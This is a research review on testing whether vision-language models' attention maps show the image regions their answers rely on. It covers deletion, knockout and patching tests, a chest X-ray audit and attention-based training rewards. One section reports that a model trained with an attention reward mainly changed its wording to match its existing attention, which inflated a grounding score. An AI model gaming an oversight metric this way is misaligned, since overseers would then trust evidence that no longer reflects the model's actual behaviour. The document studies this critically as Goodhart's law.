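In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected the 20 percent of image tokens that received the most attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured how much of the described object in RefCOCO those tokens covered. The selected tokens included 28.8 percent of the tokens on small objects, 25.1 percent on medium ones and 21.2 percent on large ones. A random selection of the same size would include 20 percent on average, but Liu, Choi and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the model can reasonably "see" the objects.

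Random boxes can be an unfair control too. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) found that attention leans consistently toward the image border. People usually put their subject near the middle of a photo, so a random box will often lie closer to the border than the true one and may collect more attention for that reason alone. Mirroring the true box from left to right gives a fairer control if the two boxes don't overlap, because the mirrored box has the same size, shape and distance from the border.

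Another control is to keep the image and change the question. *VisionQ* (2026) compares the most attended quarter of each of two maps, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. In three models, maps for different questions about one image overlapped by 27 to 29 percent, and maps for different images by 17 to 22 percent. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14 percent, so attention clearly depended on the question. The maps also separated the evidence from the rest of the image with an AUROC of 0.84. But when the same models judged the outputs of computer vision methods by a named criterion, maps for different criteria overlapped by 67 to 71 percent, so in this task attention changed little with the question.

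### Hiding parts of the image

In a deletion test, a researcher hides the part of the image with the most attention, asks the question again, and counts how often the answer changes. The same is done with random regions of equal size, and the result is the difference:

$$D=P(\text{change}\mid\text{top region hidden})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{random region hidden})$$

A clearly positive $D$ shows that the answers depended more on the highlighted regions than on other regions. It doesn't show that the attention carried the information, since boxes from a separate object detector could pass the same test.

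The largest effect comes from an attention module trained to find evidence. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added the module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, where it looks up visual information for each reasoning step. Masking the regions it attended to most cut accuracy on V\*Bench from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, roughly what guessing would give on this multiple-choice test. Masking the same number of random regions only reduced it to 77.7 percent, so the answers clearly depended on the regions the module attended to. But the training rewarded the module for matching a map from a separate vision model, so the result is not evidence about the language model's own attention.

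The language model's own attention did much worse in *AnswerMap* (2026), which divides each image into 64 cells, covers the eight highest-scoring cells in gray, and repeats questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. The attention comes from the layer that worked best on 200 RefCOCOg examples.

| Cells hidden | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most attended | 18.8% | 3.0% |
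| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Random, avoiding every method's highlighted cells | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Cells chosen by attention beat randomly chosen cells by about two to one on TextVQA but did worse than random on GQA. Attention sinks are a likely reason, since they take up most of this model's image attention at some layers and the paper describes no correction for them.

The result depends heavily on the choice of control. Random cells sometimes cover the evidence by luck, and a fair control should include those chance hits. Cells chosen to avoid every highlighted region rarely cover the evidence. Compared with these cells, attention appears nearly six times as good as chance on TextVQA and slightly better than chance on GQA.

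*NAS-PO* (2026) uses an even easier control, the patches with the least attention. It measures how often answers change after removing the top 15 percent of patches by attention, then subtracts how often they change after removing the bottom 15 percent. The difference was 0.31 in a model trained with the paper's method, which also shapes visual attention, and 0.13 in one trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Training can evidently strengthen the link between attention and answers. The absolute values are less informative, because the least attended patches may be blank wall or sky.

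A stricter control uses a map made for something else in the same picture. Wahba and colleagues did this in their test of small words such as "a." With $I_b$ for the image after hiding a fraction $b$ of it, they measured the fall in log-probability of the following noun $y$:

$$\delta(I_b)=\log\frac{p(y\mid I)}{p(y\mid I_b)}$$

They then hid the regions highlighted by the maps for the caption's other small words and subtracted the average fall this caused. A map that looks the same for every word scores zero on this test, even if it highlights striking objects. The equivalent for question answering is to hide the region highlighted by the map for a different question, which removes any credit for attention sinks or objects that always stand out.

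Log-probability also captures changes too small to alter the answer. If the probability of "29" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same but $\delta$ is 0.41. Answers the model was unsure of flip more easily, whichever region is hidden. In *AnswerMap*, hiding a random region reversed 11.2 percent of mistaken "yes" answers about objects in POPE, but only 1.4 percent of correct ones, so two maps are comparable only on the same set of answers.

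### Unnatural patches and redundant evidence

The model rarely saw gray squares in training, and one can change an answer whatever it covers. Covering random regions controls for this only if they have a similar shape to the highlighted region, because eight scattered squares disturb a picture differently from one solid block. Repeating the test with blur instead of gray is a useful check. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the most attended cells changed 19.3 percent of TextVQA answers, almost the same as with gray.

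Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. Suppose the bus shows its number on the front and on the side, and the model reads both. Hiding only one leaves the answer unchanged, so results from a test that hides one region at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (September 2026) that the faithfulness of attention varies by input, and that often no single attended region is necessary. An average $D$ of 0.2 could hide this variation, because the answers might depend entirely on the highlighted region for a fifth of the questions and not at all for the rest. Someone looking at one map would not know which group it belongs to.

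Insertion tests handle redundancy better. They start from an image with almost no content and reveal the highlighted region first. Bousselham and colleagues blur the starting image so strongly that only its overall structure remains. If the answer returns after little of the image is revealed, the region was sufficient for it, so a map highlighting either bus number would pass. But a region can be sufficient without being what the model used, and a blurred street may already suggest a bus.

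*Saliency-R1* (2026) puts deletion and insertion on a common scale. It records the average log-likelihood $\ell$ of the model's original response and rescales it between a blank image and the full one:

$$s=\frac{\ell(x')-\ell(x_{\text{blank}})}{\ell(x)-\ell(x_{\text{blank}})}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, with 5, 15 or 30 percent of its pixels removed or revealed. If the log-likelihood is −1 with the full image, −3 with a blank one and −2.5 after deletion, $s$ is 0.25. A good map has a low score for deletion and a high one for insertion. Bousselham and colleagues measure perplexity instead, so in their paper a high deletion score indicates a good map. $s$ is unreliable when the response is almost as likely with a blank image as with the full one, because the denominator is then close to zero.

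### Blocking attention to chosen tokens

Blocking attention avoids gray patches because it leaves the picture intact. Liu, Choi and colleagues ranked the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B by attention. Each token's score was its highest weight with any text token in a layer, averaged over layers. They then blocked attention between the text and some of the image tokens, but left attention among the image tokens in place.

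Blocking the 10 percent of image tokens with the most attention, about 58 of 576, cut performance on TextVQA by more than half. Blocking the other 90 percent changed performance little on TextVQA or on the two other benchmarks, which cover everyday scenes and counting. This is the best evidence so far that attention weights track which tokens an answer depends on.

However, depending on a token is different from depending on a place in the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that vectors from different parts of an image grow more alike in the deeper layers of a vision encoder. They warn that removing tokens after that point may not remove the corresponding image content. The encoder's sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which summarize the whole scene and draw far more attention than other tokens, are probably in the top 10 percent. The other 90 percent may therefore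 be dispensable partly because the top tokens already hold some of their content. To settle whether a place mattered, researchers can hide its pixels before the image enters the encoder.

Tokens with little attention are also a weak control. Liu, Choi and colleagues compare against random tokens only for a different ranking, which counts a token as important if its attention is concentrated in a few layers. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with the same share of tokens blocked in each case.

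| Tokens blocked | V\*Bench | RealWorldQA | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Random | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| Ranked important | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Ranked unimportant | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |

Blocking the important tokens lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.5 points more than blocking random ones. Blocking the unimportant tokens raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points, so attention to those tokens had been reducing accuracy. A test that counts only the correct answers lost after blocking would not detect this improvement.

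### When the model takes another route

When knockout blocks one path, a model can sometimes get the same information through another. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* by comparing knockout with causal patching, which replaces part of one run with the same part of another. They ask the same question about two images with different answers, such as a picture of a cup to the left of a plate and its mirror image. While the model processes the first image, they replace the text tokens' vectors with those from the second image's run. If the answer changes to match the second image, the text tokens carried the information.

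Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the second image's answer in ordinary runs on the first and second image, and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the probability in the patched run. The score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_1}{p_2-p_1}$$

A score of 0 means that the replacement had no effect, and 1 means that it had the full effect of changing the image.

Patching the text tokens in every layer makes their information conflict with that in the image tokens, so the answer shows which the model relies on. In Qwen3-VL-4B on natural images, 91 percent of answers about spatial relations matched the text tokens, compared with 3 percent of answers naming an object. When the model names an object, the last token gets information directly from the image tokens.

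When Salazar and colleagues disrupted that direct route, by knockout or by patching in corrupted vectors, the model switched to the route through the text and maintained its performance. A knockout shows how well the model performs without the blocked links, so performance may stay the same even if the model normally uses them.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made object naming rely more on the route through the text. This may be why Kadir and Sonntag found a different route from the head-attribution paper.

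Salazar and colleagues patched whole groups of tokens. Patching only the highlighted image tokens would be a natural test of an attention map, because the replacements come from a real picture. The test would need pairs of images that differ only in the evidence.

### An audit of chest X-ray models

The most thorough negative result comes from medicine, where a convincing heat map could lead a doctor to trust a bad answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the medical model MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. They used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls, to check that the tests could detect a good map.

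The first test compared attention with radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays, using maps that averaged all heads in layers 10 to 20 and kept the brightest tenth. For the original MedGemma, the coverage score was lowest for the radiologists' boxes, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for boxes of random size and 0.052 for boxes placed far away. The pattern held in a sweep over nine groups of layers. The higher score for distant boxes could be partly because attention tends to fall near the image border.

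A second test used 643 X-rays on which radiologists had precisely outlined the findings. No method of making a map from the multimodal models put more than 22 percent of the map's weight inside the outlines. The paper contrasts this with the classifiers, which served as controls and passed by beating shuffled maps on every measure. But one classifier, DenseNet, put only 20.9 percent inside the outlines, slightly less than the 21.4 percent for raw attention in the most heavily fine-tuned MedGemma.

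In the third test, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much the model's answer depended on each patch of the X-ray. They hid the patches one at a time, 256 per X-ray for most models, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then correlated these drops with the attention on each patch. A correlation of 1 would mean that the drops and the attention rank the patches identically.

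| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Share of effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so the image had almost no effect on its answers for attention to match. Qwen3-VL is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on a box, because it put a fifth of its attention inside the radiologist's box, but only 3 percent of the effect on its answers came from there.

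These maps probably carried almost no information about which patches mattered. The negative correlations are too weak to show that attention reliably points away from the evidence, and on another set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, between +0.05 and +0.06. The finding held with other fills, and gradient-based maps did no better.

The test's design makes it hard to pass, though. An enlarged heart covers many patches, so hiding one may barely affect the answer, and even a faithful map would then be compared with mostly noise. The maps also average all heads, without the head selection or sink removal that improved results elsewhere. The classifier results don't establish that a good map would pass this third test, because they come from comparisons with the outlines and a separate insertion test. In the insertion test, DenseNet beat random by 0.024, no more than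 the largest difference among the multimodal models.

Hiding the whole box avoids the problem of single patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a model specialized for X-rays whose attention they couldn't read. On the first set of X-rays, hiding the radiologist's box had no clear effect beyond that of hiding a random region of the same size (0.038, with a confidence interval that includes zero). On the other set, the extra effect was 0.568 when they covered the region with gray and 0.692 when they blurred it. A model can depend on the marked evidence in one dataset and not in another, so a test result doesn't necessarily carry over to new images.

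### Questions that barely need the region

A deletion test can also fail because the questions don't require much of the image. Lan and colleagues randomly removed 75 percent of the image tokens before the language model read them, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With no image at all, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, so the models did need some of the image.

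The researchers then took POPE questions about objects that were in the image, so the correct answer was "yes." They blacked out the object along its exact outline, blacked out the box around it, or had an image model replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model still answered "yes."

| Model | Original | Outline black | Box black | Object replaced |
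|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

Hiding exactly the right pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's yes rate by 5 points, so even a perfect attention map could hardly cause a larger drop in a deletion test. If hiding the regions a real map highlights changes 3 percent of the answers and hiding random regions changes 2 percent, the result could mean either that the map is bad or that the questions are unsuitable.

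Some of these answers are more reasonable than they look. A black shape with the outline of a dog still suggests a dog, which may be why blacking out the whole box had more effect. If a picture shows a baseball fielder, it's sensible to infer a glove even when a black rectangle covers the hand. Replacing the object is a clearer test because the correct answer becomes no. The models still answered yes in 27 to 63 percent of those cases.

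All three changes reduced the preference for "yes" over "no," measured as the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, but often didn't change the answer. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On MME, blacking out the box lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes rate from 74 to 20 percent, a large enough drop to make good maps much easier to distinguish from poor ones.

### A minimal test protocol

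A researcher who wants to claim that answers depended on the highlighted regions could proceed as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred questions that the model answers correctly, with a box around the evidence for each. Ask them again with a blank image, and again with the box hidden. The share of answers that change when the box is hidden is the ceiling. If it is low, find other questions.
2. Choose the layers, heads, sink correction and size of the highlighted region on separate pictures, and don't change them afterwards.
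3. Compare the map with the true box, with boxes of the same size at the same distance from the border, and with the map for another question about the picture.
4. Hide the highlighted region, once with gray and once with blur. For comparison, hide at least 20 random regions of the same size and shape, and the region that the other question's map highlights. Record the answer and its log-probability each time.
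5. Reveal only the highlighted region in a strongly blurred image. If the answer survives both this and the deletion, the picture probably contains redundant evidence.
6. Block the text tokens' attention to the highlighted image tokens, and to random sets of equally many. Also block sinks that receive a similar amount of attention, to check that the loss of attention alone does no damage. When Kadir and Sonntag matched their random heads by attention in this way, all of their necessity effects remained.
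7. Report the results for each type of question separately, with the ceiling and the spread of the random controls.

Suppose that hiding the human-drawn box around the correct region changes 60 percent of answers, hiding the highlighted region changes 34 percent, and hiding random regions changes 8 percent. After subtracting the effect of hiding random regions, hiding the highlighted region has half the effect of hiding the human-drawn box, (34 − 8)/(60 − 8). If blocking attention to the highlighted region's tokens changes almost no answers, the answers still depended on the region, but the information may have reached them by a route that the map doesn't show.

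## Whether a higher score means a better answer

A deletion test shows whether an answer depended on a region, but someone who has to act on the answer mainly wants to know whether it is right. A grounding score could help if low scores regularly accompanied wrong answers or hallucinations, which are confident statements about things the image doesn't show. It could do this without being faithful, as long as it tracked whatever makes answers go wrong. The usual measure of how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

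### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that sharply focused attention goes with a trustworthy answer. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and pooled 3,090 questions: 1,000 from POPE's adversarial set, 90 open-ended ones and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. Their companion paper from June, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, reports the same main results.

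For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens to produce a single map. They then computed the map's entropy and counted the separate clusters among its brightest patches. Both measures had near-zero correlations with correctness, 0.001 for the number of clusters (as reported in the first section) and −0.012 for entropy. Both 95 percent confidence intervals stay within 0.05 of zero, so the sample was large enough to rule out even a modest linear relationship across the pooled questions.

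The table gives the AUROC of several warning signs on only the POPE questions. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is correct, using the model's vector at one layer.

| Warning sign | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and clusters of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
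| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Entropy and cluster counts discard most of a map, so Mann and colleagues also trained a network on LLaVA-1.5's maps from all 32 layers, which give 18,432 numbers per question. The network reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about whether an answer is correct, though much less than the best hidden state. This comparison depends on which hidden state is used, because a linear probe on the last one reached only 0.620.

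Attention could probably yield a higher figure than 0.725. The network's first layer alone has about 19 million weights, but with a 60 percent training split, the network would have had only 600 POPE questions to learn from. It also received no information about the object's location, so it could learn that certain attention patterns are bad signs but not that the attention was on the wrong object.

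The hidden-state probe's 0.956 may not carry over to other tasks either. POPE answers are all yes or no, so if most of a model's mistakes are false yeses, a probe can beat guessing just by detecting that the model is about to say yes. On VQA v2, the June paper reports an AUROC of 0.795 for PaliGemma's probe and 0.892 for the plain probability of the answer. For Qwen2-VL, the figures are 0.778 and 0.892. Some of the June paper's other numbers look like copying errors, since its probe results on the open-ended questions are identical to its POPE results for all three models. For PaliGemma on the open-ended questions, the June paper reports 0.738 and the May paper reports 0.834.

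The models still appear to use the patches they attend to, since hiding the most attended ones lowered accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, as the first section described.

### Entropy from layer to layer

Mann and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to how attention changes with depth. In LLaVA-1.5, entropy falls by about 2.5 at layer 2, stays nearly flat for about 28 layers and rises by about 1 at the end. With natural logarithms, a fall of 2.5 is equivalent to narrowing an even spread over all 576 patches to an even spread over about 47, a twelfth as many. PaliGemma's entropy declines steadily, and Qwen2-VL's attention sharpens again at layers 17 and 25 of its 28 layers.

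These curves are only rough guides. According to a figure caption in the same paper, PaliGemma's attention stays broad, while LLaVA-1.5's entropy reaches its low level by about 30 percent of the depth, or roughly layer 10.

The proposed explanation for LLaVA-1.5 is "symbolic detachment," meaning that the model's attention settles in early layers and the answer forms in later ones, by which time the map is out of date. As evidence, Mann and colleagues show that the image tokens' vectors barely change between layers 5 and 28. But the text tokens' queries can keep changing while the image tokens stay the same. Knockout experiments also showed that LLaVA-1.5's text tokens get most of the image information they use in layers 4 to 20, so a map from those layers isn't out of date.

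Visual attention sinks are a simpler explanation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they appear at layer 2, where the entropy falls, and both the sinks and the low entropy persist to the last layer. Sinks would make the map look focused whether the answer is right or wrong. Neither paper describes removing them.

Mann and colleagues give an example in which PaliGemma answered that a dog on a surfboard wasn't wearing a collar, although it was. They present this as sharp attention on the dog followed by a wrong answer. But the map's entropy was 0.321, which by their formula means that at least 90 percent of the weight was on a single patch. That looks more like an attention sink than attention to the dog.

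### What the null result covers

The papers test only how sharp attention is, and sharpness is an unreliable sign of a correct answer. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in about 22 percent of the correct LLaVA-1.5 answers they examined, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day, where broad attention is appropriate. In about 15 percent of the errors, attention was tightly focused on the right object, a pattern also seen in the work on layers.

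Mixing question types can therefore hide a relationship that holds within one of them. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the scores did no better on POPE alone, where all the questions are of one type.

Averaging over all heads is another limitation, because most heads' maps contain little information about the question. Mann and colleagues tried selecting heads by their direct contribution to the output. With those heads, the best combination of attention features explained less than 1 percent of the variation in correctness in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but 8 percent in PaliGemma. The PaliGemma result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is weak but stronger than the paper's description of it as "near-random" suggests.

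The models are also small and no longer recent. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied four newer models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The hidden states at the end of the prompt were better than the image tokens' vectors at predicting whether the answer would be right. This supports using hidden states to warn of wrong answers, but it doesn't settle the question about attention maps, because the study's attention features cover only links between neighboring prompt tokens.

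Vo and colleagues also show why even a perfectly placed attention map would not reveal some errors. A model recognized a pale tussock moth in a photograph but gave its native range as the East Coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia. Attention to the moth would have been correct, but the model's information about the species was wrong. In their data, some wrong answers came from failing to recognize the subject and others from missing or inaccessible facts. A grounding score could at best help detect the recognition failures.

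### Evidence in favor of placement

Scores that measure where attention falls have done somewhat better, though the published evidence is thin. In *SATORI-R1*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured what share of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's image attention fell inside boxes around the relevant regions, using 2,000 images. They report higher accuracy when this share was higher.

Object size alone could explain why correct answers have higher attention scores, since larger bounding boxes collect more attention and models answer questions about larger objects more accurately. A convincing test would compare questions whose boxes are about the same size, and would check whether the score still helps predict correctness once the probability the model assigns to its answer is known.

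For each attention head in Qwen3-VL-8B, Berger and colleagues correlated attention to the objects mentioned in the model's reasoning with the accuracy of its answers. They kept the two heads with the highest correlation, both in layer 22. The best two of more than a thousand heads could correlate well by chance on the data used to choose them, but a similar correlation appeared in a second dataset. So a few heads may help flag wrong answers, even though the average of all heads doesn't. The correlation doesn't show how many wrong answers they would catch.

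### Real and hallucinated objects

Hallucinated objects are a problem for placement scores because an object that isn't in the picture has no correct box. Researchers can instead compare how much attention the model gives the image when it names real objects and when it names hallucinated ones.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared attention to the image for real and hallucinated objects in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In each model, words for objects attend strongly to the image in certain middle-to-late layers, such as 20 to 27 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Within those layers, the image's share of attention did not differ significantly between real and hallucinated objects in any of the four models. For both, the share was clearly higher than for words that don't name objects. A high share therefore suggests that the model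 is naming an object, but not that the object is in the image.

Wang and colleagues then used attention only to choose which image tokens to examine. They took the tokens that the object's word attended to most, converted those tokens' vectors into words with the logit lens, and checked whether the object's name or a close synonym was among the top three words. For objects that were in the image, the decoded words usually matched. When LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated a handbag, its attention was on patches such as folds of clothing, and the decoded word was "bottle."

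In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this check caught about 80 percent of the hallucinated objects, and about 79 percent of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.79. If a fifth of the objects in the descriptions are hallucinated, as in the paper's tests of a remedy, flagging every object would give an F1 of 0.34. F1 was lower in the other models, falling to 0.70 in Qwen2-VL-7B, where the logit lens gives meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. Wang and colleagues also note that sinks may add noise to the choice of patches.

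Masking the attended patches separated the hallucinations into two types. The model stopped mentioning a handbag when the patches it had attended to for that word were masked. It had relied on those patches and misread them, so the attention map was faithful even though the answer was wrong. In a kitchen image, the model still mentioned a microwave after masking, and its attention moved to other patches. The original patches had decoded to "vent," so their vectors reflected what was in the picture. The model presumably said "microwave" because kitchens usually have one.

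For the first type, the method masks the misleading patches, and for the second it replaces the model's word probabilities with those decoded from the image. Together, these changes cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with at least one hallucinated object from 49.8 to 26.8 percent, as measured by CHAIR. CHAIR only checks for 80 types of object, so replacing a wrong word with one outside that list always counts as an improvement. In one corrected description, two benches became "two Hinweis signs" (Hinweis is German for "notice"), and CHAIR doesn't check whether the picture contained any such signs.

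### The pull toward the border

An object's position in the image also affects its score. Berger and colleagues measured this in four recent models with 1,800 questions about images. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, then divided the share of attention that a group of patches received by the group's share of the image. A value of 1 means that the group received attention in proportion to its area. The last row applies the same calculation to the boxes that people drew around the evidence.

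| | Outermost ring of patches | Rest of the image | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

All four models give the border of the image more attention than an even spread would, while people find the evidence there about half as often as an even spread would predict. In every model, the patch that gets the most attention is on the border, and it usually gets far more than the rest. This suggests attention sinks, which are patches that draw attention regardless of their relevance.

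A bus at the edge of a photograph will therefore tend to get a higher grounding score than the same bus in the middle. If photographers also crop less important things at the edge, high scores could correlate with harder questions. Dividing each map by the model's average map, or by its map for a generic prompt, should remove much of this bias.

### Rewarding attention to the objects mentioned

Some researchers have tried to make the score more meaningful by training models to raise it. In Self-Saliency, the method from the border study, Berger and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B reason in writing and split the text into steps. For each step that describes the image, a separate model, Grounding DINO, draws boxes around the objects mentioned. The model then receives a reward for attending to those boxes, along with the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format. With $a(p)$ for the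 attention on patch $p$, averaged over the step's tokens, and $u$ for the patches inside the boxes, the score for a step is

$$\phi=\frac{\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{p\in u}a(p)}{\max_{p}a(p)}$$

The attention comes from the two selected heads in layer 22.

A model can raise this score by attending more to what it describes, or by describing things it already attends to. To separate the two, Berger and colleagues gave the same 200 written chains of reasoning to the models from before and after this training and measured their attention. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention inside the boxes was 0.462 both before and after. Across all heads in layer 22, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a statistically significant but very small increase.

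The text changed much more. The average response shrank from 230 to 150 tokens, and the steps referred to larger regions. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly changed its wording to match its existing attention. A reader who compared the maps with the reasoning would see better agreement and could easily think the model's attention had improved.

The score can also rise in a third way, when attention moves from a sink to other background patches. Suppose the patches in the box receive 0.002 each on average and a sink in the corner receives 0.1, so the score is 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02. If the sink drops to 0.05 and the difference moves to other background patches, the score doubles to 0.04 without any more attention on the object. Something similar happened during training, when the two heads shifted attention from the corners mostly to other parts of the border, with a smaller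 share going to the center.

When Berger and colleagues divided by the average attention instead of the maximum, shifting attention within the background no longer raised the score. Training with that version was no more accurate than training without an attention reward. Part of the benefit of the version that used the maximum may therefore have come from weakening the sinks, although they set the reward's weight in the average version by a conversion instead of tuning it separately.

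With the attention reward, the model averaged 64.3 over 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without it and 61.1 for the original model. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the middle of the picture gave 63.4, and using boxes for the objects in the question gave 63.3, so the gain seems to depend on matching the boxes to the reasoning. But the paper's error bars cover only the choice of questions, and the 0.8 gap could change with another training run.

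A model can, however, become better at attending to what it mentions without becoming less prone to hallucinate. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, the trained model scored 55.7, the lowest of the seven systems compared, while the original model scored 63.2. Most of that loss came from the rest of the training, since a version trained without the attention reward also fell, to 57.1. On POPE, the trained model was level with the original.

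### Rewarding boxes and image-dependent words

SATORI, Shen and colleagues' method, rewards what the model writes, although it is sometimes grouped with methods that reward attention. The model describes the picture, gives the coordinates of the relevant region, and then answers. It is rewarded when its description and box match the reference. Training with SATORI raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on MMBench from 60.8 to 76.5, while reinforcement learning with ordinary free-form reasoning reached 64.6.

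Better-focused attention is unlikely to explain much of the 12-point gap in accuracy, although Shen and colleagues credit part of the gain to it. Before any training, the model put an average of 26.6 percent of its image attention in the right region when prompted for a description and a box, and 26.2 percent when prompted for free-form reasoning, a difference of 0.4 points.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards a model for attending to the image at the words that depend on it. The first stage of training adds a special marker before the reasoning and trains the marker's attention in the last four layers to fall mostly inside boxes around the evidence. The second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, masks the evidence in the image and measures how much the model's prediction for each word of a response changes. Words whose predictions change a lot count as image-dependent. The model gets the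 attention reward if its answer is correct and these words attend to the image more than twice as strongly as the other words do.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the second stage's reward raised the average over seven benchmarks from 49.2 to 51.3. The most informative gain is on DynaMath, where the score rose from 24.2 to 26.8. DynaMath presents each mathematics problem in ten visual variants, and a model gets credit only if it solves all ten. A model that guesses from the wording would struggle to improve on this benchmark, so the reward probably did strengthen the model's use of the image.

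Giving the attention reward too much weight hurt the 3-billion-parameter model's results on DynaMath. The ratio of its strict score to its ordinary accuracy peaked at 37.7 with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, the ratio fell below its level without the reward. Training the marker's attention too strongly in the first stage had the same effect.

*Faithful-MR1* also reports that the trained model uses visual information more faithfully. On geometry problems whose key information appears only in the figure, the model correctly stated 61.3 percent of the important visual facts, down from 65.2 percent before training. Its solutions used 66.7 percent of the facts it stated, up from 63.3 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all important facts that it both stated and used, which was about 41 percent before and after training. The second percentage rose because the model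 mentioned fewer facts that it didn't need. Accuracy rose from 26.5 to 45.1 percent, so something else in the training must explain most of the improvement.

### What optimizing the score does to it as evidence

A high score is evidence of good grounding only if well-grounded answers get one more often than badly grounded answers do. Suppose that before a model is trained on the score, 70 percent of its well-grounded answers and 20 percent of its badly grounded ones get a high score. If half of all answers are well grounded, a high score raises the probability of good grounding from 50 to 78 percent. Suppose training then raises the two rates to 95 and 80 percent, while half of the answers are still well grounded. The average score is much higher, but a high score now raises the probability only to 54 percent.

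This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Self-Saliency shows how this can happen, since shorter text and weaker attention sinks raise the score without changing the share of attention on the described objects. Earlier experiments that moved attention directly onto the target object showed that this attention can more than double without any gain in accuracy.

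Training with *NAS-PO* strengthened the link between attention and answers in a deletion test, so the loss isn't inevitable. The attention score alone could not have shown this, because it would have risen whether the link grew stronger or weaker.

If a model was trained with an attention reward, evidence of its visual grounding has to come from something the reward didn't cover. Hiding the highlighted region works for Self-Saliency, whose training never altered the images. It is a weaker check for Faithful-MR1, which masked the visual evidence throughout its second training stage, so a tester should at least use a different fill and new kinds of pictures. Reading attention from other heads is weaker still, since training can change those heads along with the rewarded ones. If only one of two models received such a reward, comparing their grounding scores is weak evidence of which one relies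 more on the image.

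## Comparing attention with other ways of finding the evidence

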